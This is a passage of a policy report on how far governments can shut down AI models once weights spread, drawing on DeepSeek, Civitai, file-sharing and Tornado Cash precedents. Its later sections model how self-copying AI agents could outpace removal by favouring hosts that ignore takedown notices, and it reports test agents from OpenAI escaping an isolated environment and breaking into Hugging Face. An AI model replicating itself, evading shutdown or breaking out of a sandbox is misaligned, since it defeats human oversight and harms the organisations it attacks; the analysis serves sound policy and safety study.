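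The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how short the benefit of a shutdown can be. On July 17, five weeks after Fable 5 went offline, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3 at 57, compared with Fable 5's 60. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days later. Had the order still been in force, anyone with enough chips could by then have run a model with nearly the same general score. The comparison is less informative about hacking, the subject of the order, because a general score is a poor measure of hacking ability.

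Three US security agencies alleged in September that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Fable 5. Mozilla calls the allegation "asserted, and unshown" in its report. If it is true, closed models help open ones catch up, and a developer could widen the gap between them by detecting this kind of copying.

All these estimates compare the best closed models with open ones that may need several servers. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single accelerator scored 23 points below it. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less before.

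An order to developers of closed models can therefore hold back roughly the last three to seven months of progress from someone with a rack of servers, and up to about a year from someone with a good home computer. Models with older capabilities are already on machines that the order doesn't affect.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and offered the same model through a website and a phone app. The app became popular within days, and data protection authorities began asking where users' data went.

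Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek for information on January 28. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to European data protection law. On January 30 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists reasons including storing data in China, offering a privacy policy only in English and having no representative in the EU. That day, the app was no longer in the Italian stores, but the website still worked for people who already had accounts.

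The Italian order against DeepSeek did not mention the model weights. *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, from datenschutz notizen, notes that they were freely available. Three days after the order, fdaudens, a Hugging Face user who tracked the figures, reported that the original R1 models had been downloaded two million times worldwide, and that more than 800 modified versions made by other people had over six million more downloads.

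In South Korea, DeepSeek's apps were removed from the Apple and Google stores on the evening of February 15, after the company agreed to work with the privacy regulator. People who had already installed the app or who used DeepSeek on a personal computer could keep using it. A market research firm estimated that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users in the country in late January, according to the Associated Press article *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). An official could only advise these users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information.

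Downloads resumed on April 28, after DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. This was a reasonable result for a regulator concerned about privacy, because the company changed its practices to get new Korean users.

Both authorities were addressing privacy rather than trying to remove the model, so the continued availability of its weights does not mean they failed. Running R1 on a user's own computer even solves the privacy problem, because the user's questions never reach DeepSeek. If the authorities had objected to R1 giving dangerous instructions, the same measures would have done very little, since new users could have downloaded the model or found another company that hosted it.

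### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images. Most of the files are adapters, small additions that change what a larger model produces, for example by making it draw a particular person. In January 2025 the site had 221,304 adapters, of which 33,804 imitated real people (Wagner and Cetinic, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that such models overwhelmingly targeted women. Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people on its own site, but it could not control what people did with an adapter after downloading it.

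Payment companies forced Civitai to introduce a first set of bans in April 2025, when it also made adapters of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The changes did not satisfy its card processor, and in May Civitai announced that card payments would stop on May 23, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

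On May 22 Civitai said it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, including harmless ones. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), called this a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment firms. The company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. No public order required it to delete the models.

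Civitai removed at least 50,000 models but gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies and wrote software to upload them elsewhere in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face by July. Many had names such as "Test model", so a search for the name of the person depicted would not find them. The archivists had built a website where users could look up a deleted model and get a link to its new location.

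Other sites came under pressure. Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that the models' creators were running out of easy places to host them.

The re-uploads that 404 Media found were about a tenth of the models Civitai had removed. This is a minimum, because nobody can count the copies on private disks or in closed chat groups. But the payment companies had made these models considerably harder to use, because a casual user now had to know about the archive and how to run an adapter without Civitai's own image generator.

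In a larger study, *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for uses that the major sites prohibit or restrict, from pornography to copyright infringement. One of the sites, CivArchive, lists models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules. By May 2026 it listed 8,318 models advertised for these uses, and 997 of them (12%) had been banned from Civitai but were still available. Wang, Xu and Lin do not report what share of all Civitai's banned models survived, since they could count only those they found.

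Wang and colleagues also found that CivArchive's listings jumped suddenly on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai's first policy change. They call this a mass migration from Civitai, but CivArchive copies its listings from other sites, so one bulk import could explain the jump just as well. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

### Removing models from repositories

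A government could order a repository such as Hugging Face to take a model down. Such orders would matter because a small share of models accounts for many of the downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reported that its 200 most popular models, out of more than two million, accounted for about half of all downloads. The archive behind CivArchive is also concentrated in a small number of accounts. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts.

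Hugging Face would still have to recognise the files. Most of those repositories had no description or an empty one, and the company relies heavily on reports from users. Wang and colleagues suggest that sites share the hashes (digital fingerprints) of the models they remove, which would catch exact copies. 404 Media found the re-uploaded Civitai models using a list that included their hashes, so Hugging Face could have done the same. But changing a single number in a model gives the file a new hash, so the method works much better against careless uploaders than against determined ones.

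The speed of a takedown matters more for a newly released model. People had downloaded R1 two million times within two weeks of its release, so a takedown after that would mainly have affected people who did not yet have it. They could have turned to a foreign repository or file sharing, as people did in earlier disputes over published code. In the United States, the government would also need a legal basis other than export controls, which exempt published weights.

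Repositories can remove too much or apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face took down models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Civitai's ban covered models of politicians that people might have used for satire. A government that could order removals would be tempted to protect its own leaders. A clear legal definition of what can be removed and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but slow removals.

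### Restricting chip sales

Export controls on chips can make it harder for a foreign developer to train its next open model and can limit how many people it can serve with the current one. The shortage that made Moonshot turn away subscribers suggests that the effect on serving users can be large. thezvi argues that it would be self-defeating to respond to strong Chinese models by selling China the chips to run them and train better ones.

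Chip controls do much less to stop people from running a copy of a model that already exists. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4-bit precision runs on an ordinary laptop, so a control strict enough to stop it would have to cover much of the consumer computer market. Chips already sold will also keep working for years. Small models keep improving, so the same laptop can run a more capable model each year. Export controls are better suited to delaying large services and future models than to stopping people from running current models.

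### Holding users responsible

The law can punish what people do with a model even if no company can switch the model off. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers commits a crime whichever model they use. When Transformer examined the Civitai archive in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, sharing fake sexual images without consent was illegal in both the United States and Britain, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools for making them.

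Punishing people who misuse a model leaves lawful users alone, which is its main advantage over a takedown. But the police usually act after the harm is done, and they have to find the user first. A closed developer can give investigators a record of what a suspect asked, but a self-hosted model may leave no record outside the suspect's own computer. Criminal penalties also have little effect on a hacker in a country that won't extradite.

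A government could go further and ban possession of a particular model. This would give investigators a reason to act before anyone was hurt. But it would also make potential offenders of a very large number of people who had downloaded the model lawfully, including researchers who study how to defend against it. Such a ban would be easier to justify for a file with almost no legitimate use, such as an adapter made to produce sexual images of one real person, than for a general model that can also write code and translate letters.

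Owners who want to obey a shutdown order may not be able to do so quickly. ITPro reported that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in a worrying result. Still, regulators could usefully require hospitals or power companies that host their own models to practise turning them off.

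### Conditions before release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still delay or prevent the release. It could require tests for dangerous capabilities and allow publication only if the results were acceptable. It could also give security teams early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers got the model.

Safeguards inside the model are a weak substitute, because users can often remove them with further training. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to undo but difficult to apply to hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

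Governments could do much more to test open models before their weights are published. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that, as of August 2026, the White House's voluntary review of new models did not cover open ones. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only once its weights were public, when the model could not have been recalled even if the results were alarming. Moonshot had offered the model as a service for at least ten days before publishing the weights, so outsiders had some time to test it first.

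The most serious objection is that a country can impose conditions only on developers within its reach. In August, eight of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese. An American rule could hold back American open models and leave users with the Chinese ones, unless China adopted similar conditions.

Supporters of open release also argue that restricting it would deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the tools that stopped that attack can stop many others. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, replies that attackers adapt much faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are compatible with testing a model before release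 and publishing it if it adds little to what attackers can already do.

A delay also helps if defenders use the time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, another open model, could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. No order could withdraw GLM-5.3 from the people who had it, but software makers could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

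## Precedent: file sharing, published code and Tornado Cash

Governments and copyright owners were trying to stop software from running on other people's machines long before anyone could download an AI model. They had the most success when the software depended on one company's servers, and the least when many people already had the code.

| Target | Central point | Who came under pressure | What stopped | What carried on |
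|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | An index on the company's servers | The company | The whole service, in July 2001 | Music on users' disks; networks without a central index |
| The Pirate Bay | A website and its domain names | Founders, hosts, internet providers | The site, for days in 2006 and weeks in 2014–15 | Copying between users; mirrors of the site |
| Megaupload | Rented servers holding the files | The company and its staff | Everything, in one day | Rival storage sites |
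| PGP | None after publication | The author | Nothing | The program, worldwide |
| DeCSS | None after publication | Websites that posted it | One magazine's copies and links | Copies elsewhere |
| youtube-dl | A code repository on GitHub | GitHub | The repository, for 24 days | Installed programs and other copies |
| Tornado Cash | Its website and the services people used to reach it | Users, service companies, developers | Most use | The core program |

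### Napster and its successors

Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy music from each other's computers. When a user logged in, the program sent a list of their songs to Napster's servers, which combined the lists into a searchable index, according to LexPlug's *A&M Records v. Napster, Inc*. The songs stayed on users' disks.

After record companies sued Napster, a federal court in California ordered it in July 2000 to stop helping people copy the companies' music. The Ninth Circuit mostly upheld that decision in February 2001, in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*. The courts applied existing law, and Rosini (2001) wrote in *Summary of the Ninth Circuit's Decision* that the ruling did not fundamentally change copyright law. A revised order required Napster to block songs listed by the record companies, but users got around the filter by misspelling the titles. In July 2001 the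 trial judge told Napster to stay offline until the filter worked perfectly. The service, which had about 26 million users at its peak, never reopened in its original form.

By then people had other programs. A subsidiary of AOL released Gnutella in March 2000 and withdrew it within about a day, but people had already downloaded it, and other programmers worked out how to write compatible versions. Gnutella had no central index, because each computer passed searches on to its neighbours. Kazaa put its index on its users' faster computers.

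Courts could still act against the companies that distributed these programs. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company that promotes its software as a tool for copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement. Grokster closed that November. In October 2010 a court ordered LimeWire, the most popular Gnutella program, to disable searching and sharing. An unofficial version without the restrictions appeared within weeks, and the Gnutella network kept running.

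The market research firm NPD found that 9% of American internet users got music from file-sharing networks at the end of 2010, down from 16% three years earlier. Legal services also improved in those years, so the court cases can explain only part of the fall. Closing the companies behind popular programs probably still reduced use, but it did not remove the networks.

### The Pirate Bay

The Pirate Bay, a Swedish website founded in 2003, depends even less on its own servers. It only lists files and helps people find others who are sharing them through BitTorrent, a system in which everyone downloading a file also passes pieces of it to others.

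Swedish police seized The Pirate Bay's servers on May 31, 2006, but the file-sharing site was back within three days. A court convicted its three founders and a financial backer in 2009, but other people kept the site going. It changed hosts repeatedly and at one point got its connection from Sweden's Pirate Party, which campaigns against copyright restrictions. When the film and music industries threatened the party with a lawsuit in 2013, pirate parties in Norway and Spain took over providing the connection.

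The operators also made the site easier to copy by replacing most of its files in 2012 with magnet links, short strings of text that identify a shared file. One user fitted the links to more than 1.6 million files into a 90 MB archive, small enough for a cheap memory stick. Later that year the operators moved the site to rented cloud machines in two countries and said the cloud companies did not know what they were hosting. A raid on a Swedish data centre in December 2014 still took the site offline for more than seven weeks, though other people put up hundreds of copies in the meantime.

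Courts in several countries instead ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay. Poort and colleagues, in *Baywatch* (2014), found that blocking the site in the Netherlands had no lasting effect on how many people downloaded from illegal sources. Danaher and colleagues followed British internet users through three rounds of blocking. The first, in 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, and users mostly moved to other pirate sites or to services that hide a user's location. But when courts blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014, piracy fell and the affected users made more use of legal services. The film industry had given money to the research centre behind the British study, but the finding that the first block failed did not favour the industry.

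The British results suggest that blocking works better when it covers most of the alternatives at once. If an order covered only one open-weight model, customers could likewise switch to another. Authorities worried about a dangerous capability would therefore do better to act against a whole group of comparable models, though this would also affect many more lawful users.

### Megaupload's lawful customers

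Megaupload let users store files on its servers and share links to them. On January 19, 2012, the US government seized its domain names and unsealed criminal charges, and police in New Zealand arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom, and three colleagues. The service, which had around 150 million registered users, went offline within a day. Three days later a competitor, FileSonic, stopped letting users share files with each other, although nobody had ordered it to.

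Danaher and Smith, in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared countries where Megaupload had been more and less popular, and estimated that its shutdown raised film studios' digital revenues by 6.5% to 8.5%. Some users moved to other pirate sites, but evidently not all. The shutdown worked so well because Megaupload stored files centrally. Napster's users still had their music after it shut down, whereas people who had stored files only on Megaupload lost them when the service closed.

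This was just as true of lawful customers. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio, kept his videos on Megaupload and had lost his own copies when a hard drive failed. His files were on machines that Megaupload rented from Carpathia Hosting in Virginia. Investigators copied the data they needed and told Carpathia they had finished with the servers. Megaupload could not pay the rent because the government had frozen its money, and Carpathia said storing more than 1,100 idle servers cost it $9,000 a day. Goodwin asked a court to order the return of his files. The government replied that it did not have them and suggested he could sue the companies. The court never ordered their return. In Europe, the hosting company Leaseweb erased another 630 of Megaupload's servers in 2013.

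An AI company's customers may also keep documents, customised models and records on its servers. If an authority shuts down the company and freezes its money, somebody has to pay for storage and let lawful customers retrieve their data. The shutdown order could set aside part of the frozen money for this and keep the storage running after the model stops. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve its weights and usage records, but not necessarily its customers' data.

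### PGP and Bernstein

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypts email so that only the intended recipient can read it. PGP soon spread abroad over the internet. US law at the time classed strong encryption as a munition, and in 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported PGP without a licence.

The investigation put pressure on Zimmermann but could not take PGP out of circulation. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules treated printed material differently from software. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program. Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in January 1996 without charging him.

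In *Bernstein v. United States*, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, who later closed Napster, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

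*Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. It also applies less well to open-weight models than to ordinary programs. A programmer can read encryption code and learn how it works, but nobody can learn much by reading a model's billions of weights. An open model's developer could still argue that publishing weights helps researchers communicate, since they study and modify the files, but a court would have to go beyond *Bernstein* to accept that argument.

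### DeCSS and youtube-dl

DeCSS, a short program that removes copy protection from DVDs, appeared online in October 1999, and film studios sued several people who posted it. In August 2000 a federal court in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing the program or knowingly linking to it. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. The appeals court accepted that code is speech but held that the government may regulate what the code does when somebody runs it. This reasoning would help a government defend a restriction on model weights that can be used for cyberattacks.

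The order bound the magazine but could not remove the copies of the program already in circulation. Opponents of the ruling printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem. In a separate California case, an appeals court lifted an injunction in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that it was no longer a trade secret. Norwegian prosecutors failed to convict Jon Lech Johansen, the teenager who had helped write it.

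The music industry had more success with **youtube-dl**, a program for downloading online videos, but only briefly. On October 23, 2020, it sent a legal notice to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and develop code. GitHub removed the program's main repository and 17 copies without a court order. Users posted new copies, some of them on GitHub. The program's developers then removed tests that referred to copyrighted music videos, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in a letter that the program was lawful. GitHub restored it on November 16. GitHub also promised to have experts review such claims and set up a $1 million legal defence fund for developers.

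People who already had youtube-dl could still use it during the removal, but it needs frequent updates because video sites keep changing. A longer removal might have made the program useless unless its developers found somewhere else to work on it. A downloaded AI model doesn't need such updates, although other models overtake it.

### How Tornado Cash runs without a host

Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that anyone can read. Someone who knows which Ethereum address is yours can see every payment you make from it.

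A user breaks this link by putting a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (a unit of Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's money and later withdrawing the same amount to a new address. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe the steps:

1. The user's computer generates a secret number and calculates a code from it. The user sends the code to the pool along with the deposit.
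2. The pool adds the code to a public list. Nobody can work out the secret from the code.
3. To withdraw, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the codes without revealing which.
4. The pool checks the proof and pays the new address. A third party called a relayer can submit the request and pay the network fee, so that the user does not have to fund the new address from an old one.

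If 1,000 people have each made one deposit in a pool, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal. A pool with only one depositor offers no privacy.

Each pool is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that about 7,500 computers kept copies of Ethereum's ledger. Each computer that processes the ledger can run the contract and check the result, so turning one off does not stop the others from running it. Tornado Cash's developers could originally alter the pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up that power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, which left at least twenty contracts that nobody could change or remove.

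### The August 2022 sanctions

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, including its website and 37 contracts. The Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The $7 billion appears to be the total that had passed through Tornado Cash, including lawful money. The analytics company Elliptic estimated the criminal part at about $1.5 billion.

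The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash. They could not stop the contracts, but most people reached them through companies, which acted quickly. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. The main website went offline. Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze the USDC held at the listed addresses. Cristodaro and colleagues add that major wallets (the apps people use to hold cryptocurrency) blocked Tornado Cash or displayed warnings. Companies that pass users' requests to the blockchain refused to handle its transactions.

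Some of this went further than the law required. In September the Treasury explained that Americans could still read, copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it in read-only form. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had already reposted it for his teaching and research.

Lawful users lost a useful tool when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash. One had used it to keep his donation to Ukraine's war effort anonymous because he feared Russian hackers, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). Users with money in the pools could apply to the Treasury for a licence to withdraw it.

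### How far use fell

Every transaction is public, so researchers could measure how use of Tornado Cash changed after the sanctions. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that 230 users withdrew 48,900 ETH on the day of the announcement, and that daily deposits then fell by about 83%. Brownworth and colleagues compared the period from January 2020 until the sanctions with the following sixteen months or so. They found that average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and that deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72%.

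Cristodaro and colleagues found an even larger fall, of more than 90% within a month, on Ethereum and two other blockchains. The difference is partly due to the starting point. They report more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, which may describe the busiest months. That figure cannot be an average since launch, because their table lists only about 202,000 deposits there in five and a half years. The New York Fed's 72% is the safer estimate of the long-term fall, but all three studies show that most users left at once.

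They agree less about **the money in the pools**. Brownworth and colleagues found that by the end of 2023 the balances had recovered in all but the largest pool. Cristodaro and colleagues wrote that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. But deposits minus withdrawals in their table show that about 148,000 ETH was still there in June 2025, compared with just over 200,000 before the sanctions. The remaining ETH was worth more than $300 million at that month's price. So a substantial number of people still trusted the contracts with large sums, even though far fewer used them each week.

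The remaining users included some of those the Treasury most wanted to stop. In March 2024 Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers had returned to Tornado Cash to launder stolen funds. It suggested that they had few alternatives left after the authorities closed mixers such as Sinbad that were run by identifiable operators.

### One willing company was enough

A transaction on Ethereum takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, the batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger every 12 seconds. Most blocks come from specialist companies called builders, which can leave out any transaction. If every builder had left out Tornado Cash transactions, the service would have been very hard to use.

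At first many large Ethereum block builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. In August 2023 a federal trial court in Texas ruled that the sanctions were lawful, and Brownworth and colleagues found that several big builders then stopped. By late 2023 one company, Titan Builder, accounted for nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions in the large builders' blocks. Titan built 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks that year.

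Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because so much depended on one company. Their worry about the future is reasonable, but the effect on users was small. If one block in ten accepts a transaction, the average wait is about two minutes. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions also brought in lower fees than other blocks, which suggests that the companies still handling them were acting on principle, so fines or threats to their profits might not have changed their minds.

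A government that asks cloud companies to refuse a small customer has the same problem, since one willing host is enough.

### The Fifth Circuit's ruling and the delisting

Six users sued the Treasury, and on November 26, 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, ruled in their favour. The sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that property must be something a person can own, which includes being able to keep others from using it. Nobody can keep others from using an unchangeable contract. The court added that the sanctions did not stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money, because the contracts kept working for anyone with an internet connection.

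The ruling was narrow and did not protect contracts that somebody can still change. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the court also did not decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, citing a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that the sanctions raised, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes that the Treasury kept one developer, Roman Semenov, on the list. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no real recovery in use by mid-June. Three months is a short time to judge, but they give a plausible reason. When users leave, the pools offer less privacy, so others have less reason to come back.

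The ruling would not help the operator of a hosted AI model, who can change the service or cut people off. Published weights are closer to the code in that case, because the developer can't stop anyone who has a copy from using it. But developers often release weights under a licence and claim legal rights over them, so the Treasury could argue that the weights are property.

### Prosecuting the developers

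Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that the sanctions ruling still left the Justice Department largely free to prosecute the people involved.

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's three main developers, in August 2022. A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. In February 2025 he was released with an electronic tag to prepare his appeal. American prosecutors charged Semenov and the third developer, Roman Storm, in August 2023.

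A New York jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. Jurors could not agree on the more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and to violate sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors requested an October 2026 retrial on both.

At a hearing on April 9, 2026, Storm's lawyers asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to throw out the conviction. They argued that knowing some people misuse a program does not prove criminal intent. Prosecutors replied that besides writing code, Storm had kept Tornado Cash running and updated, and had earned millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that Failla asked whether creating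 Tornado Cash was itself a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be.

Where courts draw this line matters to anyone who publishes an AI model. A developer who posts weights and has no further involvement with them resembles a programmer who wrote a finished program. A developer who also runs a website for the model, updates it and collects fees, knowing that criminals use it, is more like Storm. Neither prosecution stopped the Tornado Cash contracts, which had been able to run without their developers since 2020. The threat of prison may still discourage other developers, including some whose software would have been mostly beneficial.

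### How well the comparison with AI holds

Copying a model is much like file sharing. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone shared them through BitTorrent. Meta sent removal notices to websites but could not get the weights back.

**Running a model** takes far more hardware than file sharing or Tornado Cash, which need very little. In 2014 The Pirate Bay used 21 rented virtual machines with a total of 182 GB of memory, less than an eighth of the space Kimi K3's weights alone take up. BitTorrent also gains capacity as it grows, since each person who downloads a file helps send it to others, whereas each additional chatbot user needs more computing from the operator. Someone could copy the list of everything on The Pirate Bay onto a memory stick and reopen the site the same day, but reopening a chatbot with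 ten million users would require thousands of new chips.

An AI developer could not avoid this by putting the model on a blockchain, because blockchains are extremely slow computers. To produce one token, a 27-billion-parameter model running as an Ethereum contract would have to do about 27 billion multiplications and as many additions. Ethereum charges 5 units of "gas" for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, for a total of about 216 billion units. Brownworth and colleagues give a limit of 30 million units per block. At that limit, the model would use every block for a whole day to produce one token, even ignoring the gas needed to store the weights. Ethereum has since raised the limit, but the model would still take hours per token.

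A large AI service is therefore closer to Megaupload than to Napster's successors. Its weights are stored and its computations run in data centres that companies own or rent, and a government with power over those companies can shrink the service quickly.

The large fall in Tornado Cash's use is a poor guide to what would happen with self-hosted models. Its users lost privacy whenever others left, but a model on someone's own computer works just as well if everyone else stops using it. Much of the fall also came from people's fear of breaking the law. That fear deters ordinary users and businesses, but the return of the North Korean hackers suggests it deters criminals much less. It would not directly affect an AI agent running without human control, though it could still make companies less willing to rent machines to whoever was paying for the agent.

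## Systems copied across providers and countries

The data centres that a large AI service needs can belong to different companies and be in different countries. When several hosts run the same system, each can stop only the copies on its own machines. To shut the system down, a government has to get every host to act before new copies replace the ones already removed.

### What a copy contains

People make copies for ordinary business reasons. A company that depends on an open-weight model may run it on two clouds, in case one fails, and keep a backup of the weights with a third provider. If a court ordered the first cloud to stop the model, the company's software might move the work to the second within minutes, even if nobody at the company meant to defy the court. But the company knows where its copies are, so an order to the company could cover all of them.

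Someone who steals a closed model's weights has good reason to hide them, and the developer may not know about the theft. The thief can also store a copy on a disk without running it. A stored copy uses no chips and sends no traffic, so authorities could stop every running copy and still miss it.

An AI agent might also copy itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have identified in advanced models. Such copies would be easier or harder to stop depending on what they contain.

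An agent consists of a model and a small program that sends the model its instructions, keeps track of the task and carries out the actions the model chooses. An agent that started a hundred copies of the program on other people's machines might still depend on one model run by one company. That company could stop all hundred by refusing their requests. If the agent also copied the model's weights, each copy could keep working after the others had stopped.

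Copying weights takes longer and requires much better hardware. Sending Kimi K3's 1,560 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours, and running the copy would require around 32 H100 chips. A 13.5 GB model that could run on a laptop would take under two minutes to send but would be much less capable. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. This is more plausible for the small program or a small model than for a frontier model's weights.

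### Copying against removal

Whether a copied system spreads or dies out depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. If a copy lasts L hours and starts another every T hours, then:

new copies per copy = L ÷ T

The total grows if L/T is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose each copy lasts 48 hours (L) and makes another every 24 hours (T), so that it makes two in total, the second just before it disappears. One copy becomes two after a day, three after two days, 34 after a week and 987 after two weeks.

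Now suppose providers remove every copy within 20 hours. No copy lasts long enough to make another, and the system is gone in less than a day. Real copies would not keep to such a regular schedule. If 24 hours is the average interval, L/T is 0.83, so 100 copies would make about 83 new ones, those would make 69, and so on. The system would still die out, but only after making about 500 new copies in total.

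The 20 hours begin when the copy starts, which may be long before anyone notices it. If a provider takes three days to discover the copy and one hour to turn off the machine, L is 73 hours.

A few hosts that ignore notices can also keep an AI system spreading when most hosts comply. Suppose providers remove 90% of copies before they make any others, and the remaining 10% make 12 copies each. Each copy then makes an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 new ones, so the total grows by a fifth with each generation. Starting from 100 copies, the tenth generation would have about 620.

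A modest improvement would reverse this. The average would fall to 0.96 if providers removed 92% of copies in time, or to 0.9 if the unresponsive hosts acted soon enough to limit each copy to making nine others. But an agent that learned which hosts ignore notices could send more of its copies there. If 20% of the copies were on those hosts, the average would be 2.4.

These calculations are illustrative. They leave out the cost of hardware, the size of the weights, copies that fail to start, the limited supply of machines and what defenders learn from the first copies they find. Cost alone could stop the growth. At the rate Hyperstack charged for running Kimi K3, each copy would cost about $1,500 a day. The 987 copies in the first example would need more than 31,000 H100s and cost $1.5 million a day. An agent that broke into other people's machines would avoid this cost, but it would still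 need to find that many suitable chips.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of agents acting across several companies' systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents got onto the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 while looking for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

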